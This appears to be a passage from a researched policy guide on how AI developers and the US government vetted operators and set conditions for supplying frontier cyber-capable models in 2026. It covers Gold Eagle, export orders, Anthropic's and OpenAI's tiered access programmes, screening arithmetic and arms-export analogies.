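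On 14 July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that the June order had called for. Companies report software flaws to it, and teams from government and industry confirm them, decide which are most urgent and work on repairs. Gold's (2026) *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* reports that the Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security and the Pentagon run it, and that one of its aims is to stop organisations from duplicating work on the same flaw. MeriTalk's *New ‘Gold Eagle’ Platform to Fight Cyber Vulnerabilities, White House Says* adds that it was accepting reports at launch.

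Gold Eagle has no stated role in approving the supply of models, so a developer cannot go there for clearance. It matters more after supply begins, because an operator that finds thousands of flaws needs somewhere to send them. The June order also directed agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. A developer that wants to supply a small hospital can cite that instruction to officials.

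The White House had its voluntary framework ready in early August and invited companies to a meeting about it, but did not publish the text. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that officials would not disclose the contents, who had seen them, or when companies would start using the framework. In September, a coalition of groups from the left and the right called for publication. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that the preview had largely left out open-source developers. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) confirmed on 10 September that the text was still secret.

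Companies also did not know how to become a trusted partner. De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* (2026) reports that about 100 organisations had access by early August, with no published criteria for choosing them. In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described membership as perhaps one of the hottest tickets in corporate America. There were still no criteria in October, when the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposed that the government's standards institute write some, based on what an organisation does. The proposal also objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the threshold for a covered model and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside is in a position to catch an error.

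Two later announcements left these matters unsettled. On 29 September, six AI companies signed a one-page accord with the White House, promising internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. On 4 October, Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials, who must report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by early February 2027. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes both, and neither includes a test for who may receive a model. A developer at the end of 2026 therefore has to ask officials directly whether they object to a particular customer.

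### The request about the UK's AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute, a UK government body, tests frontier models, often before release and always with the developer's agreement. It helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the June launch. In September the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with the institute until the US government had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that a senior official said the administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure first, and described this as its policy for every new frontier model. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg.

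Anthropic did not give the institute Claude Mythos 5.1. The company explained only that the model was available to a set of US organisations. The institute did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

Letting American defenders patch their systems first can be justified, since each additional copy or account adds a risk of leaks. But the institute was one of the few outside bodies able to find weaknesses in a model's safeguards, so withholding the model from it also removed a check on the developer. The episode came almost three months after Commerce had lifted its controls on Anthropic, so a developer that looked only for formal orders would have found nothing to stop it from supplying the institute.

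### Is this licensing without a law?

The security case for government control starts with the fear among administration officials that military or intelligence agencies in China, Russia and elsewhere could misuse these models. CIA Director John Ratcliffe compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons. Mayer Brown criticizes the order's legal basis but accepts that the public record gives some factual support for the worry about foreign military intelligence.

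Officials also need a way to respond when a developer refuses to cooperate. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that a voluntary scheme has gaps if major developers decline to take part. When a member of Congress raised this problem in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, replied that companies now knew the department had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

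Kessler's answer is also the best evidence for the critics. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that a framework isn't really voluntary if the government punishes companies that stay out. On this view, OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 because it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. Nobody outside OpenAI can prove why it agreed, but the two events were two weeks apart, and a company would have been foolish to ignore the first.

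The think tank also says the June export order starkly contradicts the clause against licensing. That is legally doubtful, because the clause covers only its own section of the executive order. But the charge is a good description of what developers faced. Anthropic needed a licence for 18 days, and OpenAI could supply its new model only to government-approved customers for about two weeks.

The two sides disagree less than this suggests about whether a government should ever be able to stop a release. Anthropic says it should, and so does the Center for American Progress, which concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and wants Congress to create a temporary power with disclosure and court review. De Mooy also accepts review before release in principle. The critics object to a power without published rules, reasons or a right of appeal.

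Not all of this seems to need secrecy. De Mooy notes that export rules have long used public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, while the government kept its assessment methods classified. A company could look up whether a product needed a licence without learning how the government would attack it. Cyber ability is harder to express as one number, but officials could at least publish the kinds of ability that trigger a review and the kinds of organisation that qualify as partners.

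Without such rules, it is hard to show that a decision was fair. The Cato Institute analyst Juan Londoño warned in June that government involvement in choosing partners could be used against companies in conflict with the administration. Anthropic was already in a separate dispute with the Pentagon, which made people suspicious of the export order, whether or not the two were connected.

The facts behind the June order are also disputed. Anthropic reported that several weaker models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws that Fable 5 had found for Amazon's researchers, and that every model it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration. If so, the bypass added almost no risk by the measure in the previous section. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but the security expert Alex Stamos reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and also found no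 risk beyond that of other public models. Stamos told reporters that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" believed the action had a factual basis.

Kessler told Congress that the order was based on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Officials may have worried more about what a better bypass could release than about those flaws, since Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. That would be a reasonable concern, but the government has not published its evaluation. The public evidence favours the critics on the reported bypass, but it is not enough to judge the wider risk.

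Procedure is another weak point. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives sent Lutnick twelve questions, published as Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). One was whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 Act requires before the department identifies an emerging technology. According to S&P Global, Kessler later testified that there had been no interagency review and that an "is informed" letter doesn't need one. He may be right about the letter, but that doesn't answer the question about emerging technology, which was the order's other legal basis.

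OpenAI accepted the limited preview as the quickest route to a general release but said this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from users, cyber defenders and partners abroad. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this objection, but it is a fair one, particularly for defenders outside the United States, who had no published way to apply. Still, each time a developer agrees to such a request, it becomes harder to call the arrangement temporary.

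### What to record when the request is informal

A formal order has a date, a signature and a legal basis that somebody can challenge in court. An informal request may be no more than a phone call. The developer can in principle refuse, so it shares responsibility for the result, and the operator that loses access has no order to appeal against. The developer should therefore write its own record on the day. The House members' questions and De Mooy's can be adapted into a list of what to put in it:

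- The name and office of the person who asked, the date, and how the request arrived.
- Whether the official called it voluntary, cited any law, or said what would happen if the developer refused.
- The exact scope: which model and version, which forms of supply, and which operators, countries or nationalities.
- The evidence the official provided, and the developer's own test of it, including whether other available models can do the same thing.
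- The date or condition that would end the request, and the official who can end it.
- If the government reviewed a list of customers, the names the developer proposed, the names the government removed or added, and any reasons it gave.
- What the developer decided, who approved the decision, and what the company told the operators affected.

OpenAI's public statement about GPT-5.6 covers only part of this list. In it, OpenAI says that the government asked for a limited preview and that the company shared the participants' names. OpenAI does not name the office that asked, any legal authority or the condition for ending the preview. It may well have all of this on file, but a customer left out of the preview could not have learned it from the announcement.

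The developer should send its summary to the official who made the request and ask for corrections. If the official confirms it, both sides have the same account of what was agreed. If the official won't put anything in writing, the developer should record that and set a date to ask whether the request still stands. Otherwise a restriction can outlast its reason because nobody remembers to lift it. If the reasons are classified, staff with clearance can keep them separately, and the ordinary file can note that they exist and who holds them.

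The file should also record the government's objection separately from the developer's own opinion of the operator. A hospital's security firm may have passed all the developer's checks but been refused because it was missing from an official list in July. If the file records only the refusal, the next reader may assume the firm failed those checks.

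## Deciding which operators qualify

Even if officials have no objection to the hospital's security firm, the developer still has to decide whether to trust the firm with a model that writes exploits. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a guide for people who want fewer cyber restrictions on Claude, explains what a firm has to prove. The programme has three tiers. Defense Access covers work such as malware analysis and confirming that a reported flaw is real. Red Team Access adds penetration testing and exploit writing. Specialized Access is for the few teams that have permission to attack systems such as power grids and interbank transfers in order to test them.

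### Seven checks

A developer can check an applicant's legal identity, ownership, jurisdiction, record of conduct, security, competence and need, roughly in that order. It makes sense to begin with quick checks that can disqualify an applicant, because looking up a company's registration takes minutes, while reading a report of its past work takes an expert an afternoon.

An individual who applies to Anthropic shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number, and the person applying on its behalf must also prove their identity. Anyone can copy a registration number from a public register, so Anthropic also needs evidence that the applicant acts for the company. It accepts an organisation's application only from an owner or administrator of the organisation's account, and it makes cloud customers run a command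 that proves they control the cloud account.

A legitimate company can still belong to someone the developer would refuse. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China and several other countries, but a company from one of them could sign up through a subsidiary abroad. In September 2025 Anthropic began refusing organisations whose owners subject them to control from an unsupported country, wherever they operate. That includes any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported countries. Anthropic reasoned that the law in a country like China can force a company to share data or help the intelligence services, whatever its managers would prefer.

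Indirect ownership can be measured by multiplying stakes or by tracing control. If a Chinese company owns 60% of a Singapore holding company that owns 60% of the security firm, multiplying the stakes gives the Chinese company 36% of the firm, which is under the limit. But it controls the holding company, which controls the firm. Tracing control is the better method because the concern is who can give the firm orders. It also covers an investor who holds 49% but appoints most of the board. With either method, an ownership rule excludes some companies that have never had any connection to an intelligence service, because it depends on what an owner could demand rather than what the firm has done.

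Besides checking whether governments permit the supply, the developer wants to know whether a court where the operator works would enforce the contract, and whether local authorities could make the operator's staff hand over their access or findings. Both depend on where the users are. A firm with British owners and a London address, whose testers all work in a country Anthropic doesn't serve, should fail the jurisdiction check even though it would pass the ownership check.

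Anthropic prefers to judge conduct by evidence it can look up. A testing firm that wants Red Team Access needs one item in its own name, such as a professional accreditation or a recent credit in the CVE list, the public catalogue of software flaws. A smaller firm without one can instead offer a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognised certificates, and a redacted report, contract or client reference from the past 12 months, though a LinkedIn profile is usually not enough.

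Evidence of an applicant's bad conduct is harder to find than evidence of good work, partly because a customer banned by one developer can apply to another. OpenAI's April action plan called for developers to share signs of abuse faster, through the Frontier Model Forum (an industry body) or something similar. Without such sharing, a clean record may only mean that this developer has never caught the applicant.

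An honest firm with poor security can let outsiders reach the model. In April 2026 Anthropic investigated a report that outsiders had reached Mythos Preview through a vendor's systems. Anthropic requires Defense Access applicants to attest that they use multi-factor authentication and that, at least every seven days, they replace their API keys (the passwords their software uses to reach the model). From 15 December 2026 they will also need phishing-resistant sign-in methods. Red Team applicants must attest to further measures, including company-controlled devices, limits on outgoing network traffic and background checks on staff.

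An attestation doesn't prove that an applicant complies, and the developer has to rely on the applicant's honesty for some attestations more than others. Anthropic's console keeps a workspace inactive if its keys break the rules, so an applicant gains nothing by lying about keys. But the developer may never learn whether the applicant ran the background checks.

Applicants must show competence because an unskilled tester can crash the system under test or overwhelm the client with findings that nobody can confirm. Skilled criminals are competent too, so competence should count in an applicant's favour only after the earlier checks. The small hospital would probably fail the competence requirement however trustworthy it is, which is why it hires a firm.

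Need comes last because it determines both whether to give access and how much. Anthropic asks applicants for Specialized Access to list what they can't do in the Red Team tier, and warns that running critical infrastructure is not a qualification in itself. It also caps users at 75 for Red Team Access and 25 for Specialized Access. The caps make sense because the developer mostly vets organisations rather than the people who type the requests, and each extra user increases the chance that one of them is a dishonest employee.

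Checks of this depth take time. Anthropic aims to answer Defense Access applications in two days and Red Team applications in two weeks, though demand has slowed Red Team reviews. It sets no target for Specialized Access. Applicants who request a high tier but qualify for a lower one get the lower one while they wait, a sensible arrangement that other developers could easily copy.

### Glasswing and the damage an attack would do

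Anthropic mostly chose the operators itself in Project Glasswing, the programme through which it first supplied Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names eleven launch partners besides Anthropic, including Cisco, CrowdStrike, JPMorganChase and Palo Alto Networks, and adds that more than 40 other organisations had access. Anthropic also committed up to $100 million in usage credits. In June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also received access.

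Anthropic said in June that a successful attack on any of the new partners' code could be catastrophic. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each partner also had to meet security requirements before getting the model.

This rule is attractive because a repair to widely used software protects everyone who runs it. A few hundred accounts are also easier to monitor than tens of thousands. If a developer has no safeguards good enough for general release, as Anthropic said of itself in June, this rule provides about the most protection possible from a small number of admissions.

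But the rule depends on the developer knowing which organisations matter. In a paper published by Aspen Digital, four Comcast employees, Vaibhav Garg, Elizabeth Chernow, Jayati Dev and Noopur Davis, argue that no single company can see the full range of technology that critical services run on. Whole sectors could stay exposed because nobody at the developer thought of them. Comcast is a communications company with an interest in early access, which may be a reason to discount the argument a little. But Anthropic acknowledged in its own announcement that power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware had not been well represented in the first group, which supports the argument.

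The rule also measures the harm an attack would do, but not whether the partner can repair the flaws the model finds. Patching was already the bottleneck by June, so a developer using this rule should probably ask each candidate how many serious flaws it can fix in a month. A small hospital will never meet a threshold anywhere near 100 million people, so it can benefit only from repairs that others make to the software it uses.

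### Daybreak and graded applications

OpenAI took applications from the start. Its *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced, in February, a pilot scheme which later became Daybreak. The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders* reported that in the spring OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Cyber was worse than Mythos at finding flaws, but OpenAI was offering it to far more people. By September, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), the programme had approved 2,000 organisations and workspaces, about ten times as many as Glasswing had admitted by June.

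An organisation applying to OpenAI describes its cybersecurity capabilities, the defensive work it plans and the account it would use. OpenAI then weighs identity and trust, risk, the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. That last factor resembles Glasswing's rule, so the two designs overlapped from the start. A large contract with OpenAI doesn't guarantee approval.

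An individual must be at least 18, have a paid plan and turn on stricter account security, which disables passwords and sign-in codes sent by text message. They also need a physical security key, a small device that proves the right person is signing in. A passkey stored in software doesn't qualify. They can then go through identity verification, but completing every step doesn't guarantee access. The key is a good test because it makes a stolen password useless, but it doesn't protect against an approved person who turns out to be dishonest.

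Access then depends on the level:

| Level | What it gives | Who can apply | Advanced requests completed, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | General models with ordinary safeguards | No application | 1.5% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| Blue | Fewer refusals on some general models | Organisations and individuals | 2.0% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| Red | Specialised cyber models, and fewer refusals on more of the general ones | Organisations | 95.0% (GPT-5.6-Cyber) |
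| Red with separate approval | GPT-6 Cyber as well | Approved Red organisations | Not in this test |

The percentages come from OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). GPT-5.5-Cyber, the earlier specialised model, completed 57.3%. Blue adds only half a percentage point, but the test is a poor guide to how often a Blue customer gets an answer in ordinary work. OpenAI built the test from requests for things like exploit chains and ways around a login, while Blue is meant for reviewing code, analysing malware and checking patches.

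The gap between Blue and Red also comes from the way OpenAI loosens its restrictions. A model such as GPT-5.6 Sol has a separate system that screens requests, and the model itself is trained to refuse some of them. In August, Blue removed the screening but left the refusal training in place. Red supplied a different model, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less.

Anthropic's tiers show a similar jump. Help Net Security reported that in the company's attack tests with Claude Opus 5.5, safeguards interrupted 46 of the 50 attempts under Defense Access and none under Red Team Access.

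OpenAI launched GPT-6 Cyber in November. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that OpenAI rates the model Critical and that it completed 95% of the tasks in a test of remote attacks. GPT-6 Astra under Blue refused all of them. According to Newsbricks' *OpenAI Introduces GPT-6 Cyber for Security Testing*, GPT-6 Cyber carries out 96% of requests to build exploits and 97% of authorised red-team requests. Because the model refuses so few requests, preventing misuse depends mostly on who gets access, which is a good reason to require a separate approval. OpenAI also verifies the customer's security set-up and accepts API requests only from approved network addresses.

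A developer can narrow a tier without removing anyone from it by leaving out newer models, as OpenAI has done with Blue. It applies ordinary safeguards to Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol for Blue customers, who need Red approval to get reduced refusals on those models. OpenAI says it is working on extending reduced refusals on Astra to Blue customers.

The two companies' designs have since become more similar. In October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced the three tiers and opened all of them to applications. Anthropic also moved Glasswing's members into Specialized Access.

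### Differential access

*Asymmetry by Design*, a 2025 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank, offers the fullest general scheme for deciding who should get which capabilities. Its central idea is differential access, in which a developer shapes who can use a cyber capability so that defenders gain more from it than attackers do. The paper describes three approaches, with tighter restrictions for more dangerous capabilities.

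The developer promotes access to the least dangerous capabilities. It leaves them open to everyone and helps defenders adopt them, since many lack the time or money to do it alone. For riskier capabilities, it manages access by giving different groups different levels of access. For the most dangerous capabilities, it denies access by default but makes exceptions for a few defenders. According to the paper, some defenders should get even these capabilities early so that they can prepare before attackers get something similar.

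The choice of how to provide access depends on the model's abilities and on the defender's role and maturity, meaning how well the organisation can use and protect what it receives. Glasswing in April was close to a policy of denying access by default, with exceptions, and Daybreak is managed access. OpenAI's September promise of $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support is an attempt to promote access within a managed scheme. Combining promotion with managed access is useful because a water utility with two IT staff may qualify for Blue and still never apply.

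OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, from August 2025, describes a Life Science Research Special Access Program, which offers a less restricted model to vetted customers in fields such as biodefence. OpenAI considers the applicant's intended use and its biosafety and security controls. Approved customers get detailed answers to dual-use questions, but the model still refuses to help make weapons.

This resembles Daybreak, but the developer can verify much less. The hospital can authorise the security firm in writing to attack the hospital's network, which makes the work legitimate. Nobody owns the population that a pathogen might infect, so nobody can give equivalent consent, and the developer has to judge the research itself. Identity checks also help less. The people behind the chikungunya grant application that Anthropic blocked may well have been who they said they were. Anthropic is right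 to keep its biology safeguards in place at every tier of the cyber programme, because a good record in penetration testing doesn't show that an operator can be trusted with virology.

### A screening example

Differential access sorts capabilities and defenders, but someone still has to identify the applicants who are lying. For example, if 50 of 10,000 applicants are malicious, and the checks stop 90% of them but wrongly reject 3% of the rest, five malicious applicants get in and about 300 honest ones (3% of 9,950) are turned away.

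Because few applicants are malicious, only about one in 1,900 of those admitted is a bad actor, and most of those rejected are honest. The checks reject about 344 applicants, of whom only 45, or 13%, are malicious, so a developer that treats a rejection as proof of bad intent will be wrong about seven times in eight.

The developer could make the checks looser or stricter. The other two rows here are invented for comparison:

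| Checks | Malicious stopped | Honest rejected | Bad actors admitted | Honest applicants turned away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 70% | 1% | 15 | about 100 |
| As above | 90% | 3% | 5 | about 300 |
| Strict | 98% | 15% | 1 | about 1,490 |

Moving from light checks to those in the middle row keeps out ten more bad actors, but loses about 20 honest applicants for each one. Moving on to strict checks keeps out four more and loses about 300 for each. Whether that is worth it depends on the capability. Losing 300 defenders is too much if the bad actor would gain only quicker malware analysis, but it may be justified if the bad actor would gain a model that breaks into power grids. The best argument for tiers is that one set of checks can't be right for both capabilities.

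The example also assumes that everybody applies once, but Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days. If every attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, three attempts each would let in about 14 of the 50 malicious applicants instead of 5, while almost all the honest ones would eventually pass. Real attempts aren't independent, because the same forged certificate should fail every time, while a careful liar learns from each refusal and submits a better one. A developer that allows new applications should therefore compare them with the old ones and look more closely when the owner or address suddenly changes between attempts.

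No published figures show how often developers reject honest applicants or admit bad actors. A developer can estimate its wrongful rejections by having a second team review a random sample of refusals. Wrongful admissions are much harder to estimate, because the bad actors who get through take care to look like other applicants.

### Who gets left out

Besides pointing out gaps in coverage, the Comcast employees write in their paper that when a developer doesn't publish its criteria, an organisation left out can't tell whether the reason was risk, relevance or relationships. Selective access also gives some companies in a sector a commercial advantage over others. Glasswing's launch list shows how this could happen. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, and a small rival bidding against either had to explain to customers why it lacked the model. JPMorganChase was the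 only bank Anthropic named, though the 40 or more unnamed organisations may have included others. The partners also got credits. None of this shows that Anthropic meant to favour anyone. A rule based on the number of people exposed will select large companies even if nobody intends to favour them.

Glasswing's eleven named partners were all American. In *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, Louise Marie Hurel of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, argues that restricting access in this way pushes other countries towards building their own models or relying on open-weight ones, many of them Chinese. Hurel accepts that there are good reasons for tiers, but objects to the lack of accountability over who sets them, what published criteria they use, and what a rejected organisation can do about it. Glasswing's June expansion partly addressed the complaint about nationality.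 But Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access with the US government, so a European grid operator that wants the top tier still depends on a foreign government's opinion of it. OpenAI likewise started its $1 billion programme in the United States, with partner countries to follow.

Developers have four replies, and they are not equally good.

AI developers can reach small organisations through intermediaries. OpenAI said in September that partners were using its cyber models in more than 35 products and services. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a similar plan, in which the customer receives a result such as a suggested patch and never prompts the model. This suits a small hospital that wants a safer network and has no use for the model itself. It may make things worse for a small security firm, because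 the intermediaries are its competitors and have access to the models when it does not.

Published tests help that firm more. It can read Anthropic's list, see that two certified testers and a year-old registration may be enough, and plan accordingly. Most of the items are hard to fake quickly, and Anthropic checks them against public registers where it can, which limits the risk that dishonest applicants will use the list to decide what to fake. The list favours applicants who can pay for certificates, and a good new firm has to wait until it is a year old. Anthropic also warns that meeting the criteria doesn't guarantee approval. OpenAI publishes the factors it weighs but no comparable list of evidence, so a firm applying for Red has less to prepare from. At the top level, Help Net Security reports that Glasswing's members keep the models they already use without a new review. Anthropic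 picked those members privately in the spring, whereas newcomers have to pass the review.

Wider tiers help the most people, and individual researchers and open-source maintainers can now apply to both companies for defensive access. But wider tiers also tend to be weaker. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across frontier models. In November, The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, citing TechCrunch, reported that some researchers felt Blue left them worse off than attackers using open-weight models with the guardrails removed. The 2.0% figure supports their complaint for exploit work. The tiers are also still far from reaching everyone who may need them. In June, Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers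 would probably need the most advanced cyber tools.

Developers have done least about the fourth reply, giving reasons and hearing appeals. Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days, and keeps the right to narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Neither company promises in its guidance to give rejected applicants a reason, or to have anyone outside the team that rejected them hear an appeal. Giving reasons is difficult because a full explanation could show a criminal which detail gave them away.

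A developer could still name the check that failed, such as identity, ownership or competence, without revealing how it detected the failure. It could also have someone outside the original team review a refusal when the applicant brings new evidence. In the screening example, that would mean reviewing no more than 344 files, most of them from honest applicants.

A larger dispute is over who should write the rules. The Comcast employees want a public process, run through existing bodies that bring government and industry together. Hurel wants developers and governments to agree on shared standards, starting with minimum disclosure while the slower formal work continues. Shared standards would spare the security firm proving the same things twice in different formats, and would make it easier to see when a developer had departed from its own rules. Giving the decision to government wouldn't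 be enough on its own, though, because the White House had its own list of trusted partners in 2026 and didn't publish the criteria either.

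## Setting the conditions on use

Once the hospital's security firm has passed the developer's checks, the two have to agree on what the firm may do with the model. They write this down as end-use conditions, the terms of supply that specify who may use a capability and for what purposes. A condition can be one line in a public policy or several pages of a negotiated contract. In 2026, two short conditions led to a court case between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense.

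### The parts of a condition

A complete condition covers the permitted purpose, the forbidden purposes, the people who may use the model, the systems they may use it on, whether they may pass it on, and what follows a breach. OpenAI's guide to Daybreak has a rule for all of these except the last:

| Part | Daybreak's rule | What it means for the security firm |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted purpose | Lawful, authorised cybersecurity work within the approved scope | It may look for weaknesses in the hospital's network |
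| Forbidden purposes | Cyber abuse, including dual-use work done with malicious intent or beyond the permission given | If the hospital allowed tests of its website, the firm may not go on to the patient records |
| Users | Approved internal users; access stays off until an administrator turns it on | It may not lend an account to a freelancer outside the firm |
| Systems | Only those the operator owns, runs or has explicit permission to test | It needs the hospital's permission before it starts |
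| Passing on | No resale, no embedding in a product, no relaying of other people's requests | The hospital gets a report but no login |
| Breach | No specific penalty | OpenAI's general terms apply |

The rule about systems is the easiest to check because it depends on a document. The firm can produce the hospital's letter to show that it was allowed to attack the appointment system. "Malicious intent" is harder to check because it depends on what the tester was thinking. OpenAI also requires the operator to work from the organisation, workspace and project named in its approval, so a request from any other project breaks the rules whatever its purpose.

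These rules still leave a gap. The guide lets an operator test systems it doesn't own if it has permission, but it also limits Daybreak to internal use and refers customer-facing work to a separate partner programme. A firm that tests hospitals' systems for a living could reasonably think both rules apply to it, so it should ask OpenAI in writing before it takes the job.

The consequences of a breach usually get too little attention. If the only penalty is to end the contract, the developer will hesitate to use it over one careless scan, and small breaches will go unanswered. Under a better condition, the operator reports the breach within a fixed number of days, the developer suspends the project concerned, and the developer ends access if there is another breach.

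### General usage policies

Most operators never negotiate any of this. They accept the developer's general usage policy, a public list of forbidden and restricted uses. The policies that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google brought into force in September 2025, October 2025 and December 2024 treat three sensitive subjects differently:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | No tracking of people's location or communications without consent; no predictive policing | No face-recognition databases without consent; no live biometric identification in public places for police | No tracking or monitoring of people without consent |
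| Weapons | No making or designing of weapons | No developing, buying or using weapons; national security work needs OpenAI's approval | No general ban, but no help with terrorism or illegal goods |
| High-risk decisions | A qualified professional must review consumer-facing output in fields such as law, health and finance | No automated high-stakes decisions without human review | No automated decisions that seriously harm a person's rights without human supervision |

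Google used to have stricter limits on weapons. Its AI Principles included pledges not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms, but Google removed both in February 2025.

The policies agree most closely on high-risk decisions, where they call for "human review", but that phrase is loose enough to include a bank clerk who approves 500 automated loan refusals an hour. A stricter condition would require the reviewer to see the applicant's file and have the power to reverse the decision.

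Requiring consent is sensible for a company that wants to track its customers, but it can't work for an intelligence agency, which doesn't ask its targets. Developers therefore write separate terms for governments. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from Anthropic's lawsuit against the Department of Defense, describes one such set. By January 2026 Anthropic's policy for defence work permitted foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but still forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Because the public policy may not apply, anyone who wants to know what an operator may do has to find out which document governs the supply.

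### Flow-down clauses and where they fail

A flow-down clause requires an operator to impose the same conditions on its own customers. The developer needs one because it usually has no contract with those customers. If a security firm gives a hospital a report containing a working exploit, the clause would require the firm to make the hospital promise not to use the exploit on anyone else's system.

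Such a promise is hard to monitor and enforce when the customer gets the model through another company. The Department of Defense used Claude Gov, Anthropic's version for national security customers, through other companies' platforms. Those companies agreed to Anthropic's usage policy, but Anthropic could not see the department's requests and had no technical means of enforcing the policy. Claude Gov included a monitor that scored requests for risk, but Anthropic could not see the scores.

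The operator in the middle can see more, but it has less reason to act because it could lose a customer by enforcing the clause. It may also have conflicting obligations. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed the department to put an "any lawful use" provision into every contract for AI services. A contractor that built a product on Claude could then have promised Anthropic to forbid two uses that its contract with the department requires it to allow.

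Questions about use can also be misunderstood as they pass along the supply chain. According to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, an Anthropic executive talking to a software vendor questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. The department heard about this and later cited it as evidence of hostility, although Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had by then told the department that the company had no objection. A contract that named one person on each side to handle such questions might have prevented the misunderstanding.

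A developer can strengthen flow-down clauses by requiring the operator to pass on the exact text, list its customers, and give the developer the right to enforce the terms directly against those customers. Alternatively, the developer can forbid the operator from passing the service on at all, as OpenAI does in ordinary Daybreak access. This is simpler, but it excludes small organisations that can only be reached through an intermediary.

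### What arms exporters do

Governments that license arms exports have long tried to control what a distant customer does with something dangerous. Their basic tool is the end-user certificate, in which the buyer identifies the final user, lists the goods, states their purpose and usually promises not to re-export them without permission. EU countries also assess each application against the eight criteria of Common Position 2008/944/CFSP, a binding set of rules from 2008. Some of the criteria would suit an AI developer better than others:

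| EU criterion | Use to a developer supplying a hosted model |
|---|---|
| 1. International obligations, such as embargoes | Carries over as a legal check |
| 2. Human rights and humanitarian law in the destination country | Carries over, if applied to the operator and the planned use |
| 3. Tensions or armed conflict inside the country | Matters mainly for government customers |
| 4. Regional peace and stability | Matters mainly for military customers |
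| 5. Security of EU members and their allies | Mostly for governments, which have the intelligence to judge it |
| 6. The buyer country's behaviour, for example towards terrorism | Becomes the operator's own record of conduct |
| 7. Risk of diversion or re-export | Carries over directly to shared accounts and resale |
| 8. Fit with the country's technical and economic capacity | Only the technical half carries over, as a check of competence |

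The first four criteria can require a government to refuse, but it only has to consider the other four. Under the second, it must refuse if there is a clear risk that the buyer might use the equipment for internal repression. That standard is worth borrowing because it requires neither proof of past abuse nor certainty about future abuse.

Checks after delivery carry over less well. Under the US State Department's Blue Lantern programme, embassy staff can visit a buyer to confirm that the goods arrived and are still in the right hands. Germany sends inspectors to count certain weapons it has licensed. These visits can establish that 200 rifles are still in the armoury, but not what anyone did with them last month. A hosted model has nothing to count. On the other hand, its supplier may be able to examine or block a single request, which no rifle maker could do with a single shot. (A model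 installed on the customer's own machines is more like the rifle.)

A model's uses also change faster than a weapon's. A howitzer serves the same purpose for thirty years, but an operator can use a model to translate documents in the morning and to rank suspects in the afternoon. A certificate of intended use signed at the time of sale soon goes out of date, so the operator should have to declare each new use before it begins.

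AI developers have no equivalent of the EU's rule on refused arms licences. When one member state refuses a licence, it informs the others, and for three years any of them that wants to approve an essentially identical sale must consult it first. The second state can still approve the sale, but it has to explain why. AI companies would probably need a government's support to copy this rule, because they compete with each other and an agreement about whom to refuse could break competition law. Anthropic has had to negotiate with governments alone, and Hurel warns in a paper for RUSI that every company has to do so when there is no common standard.

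### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

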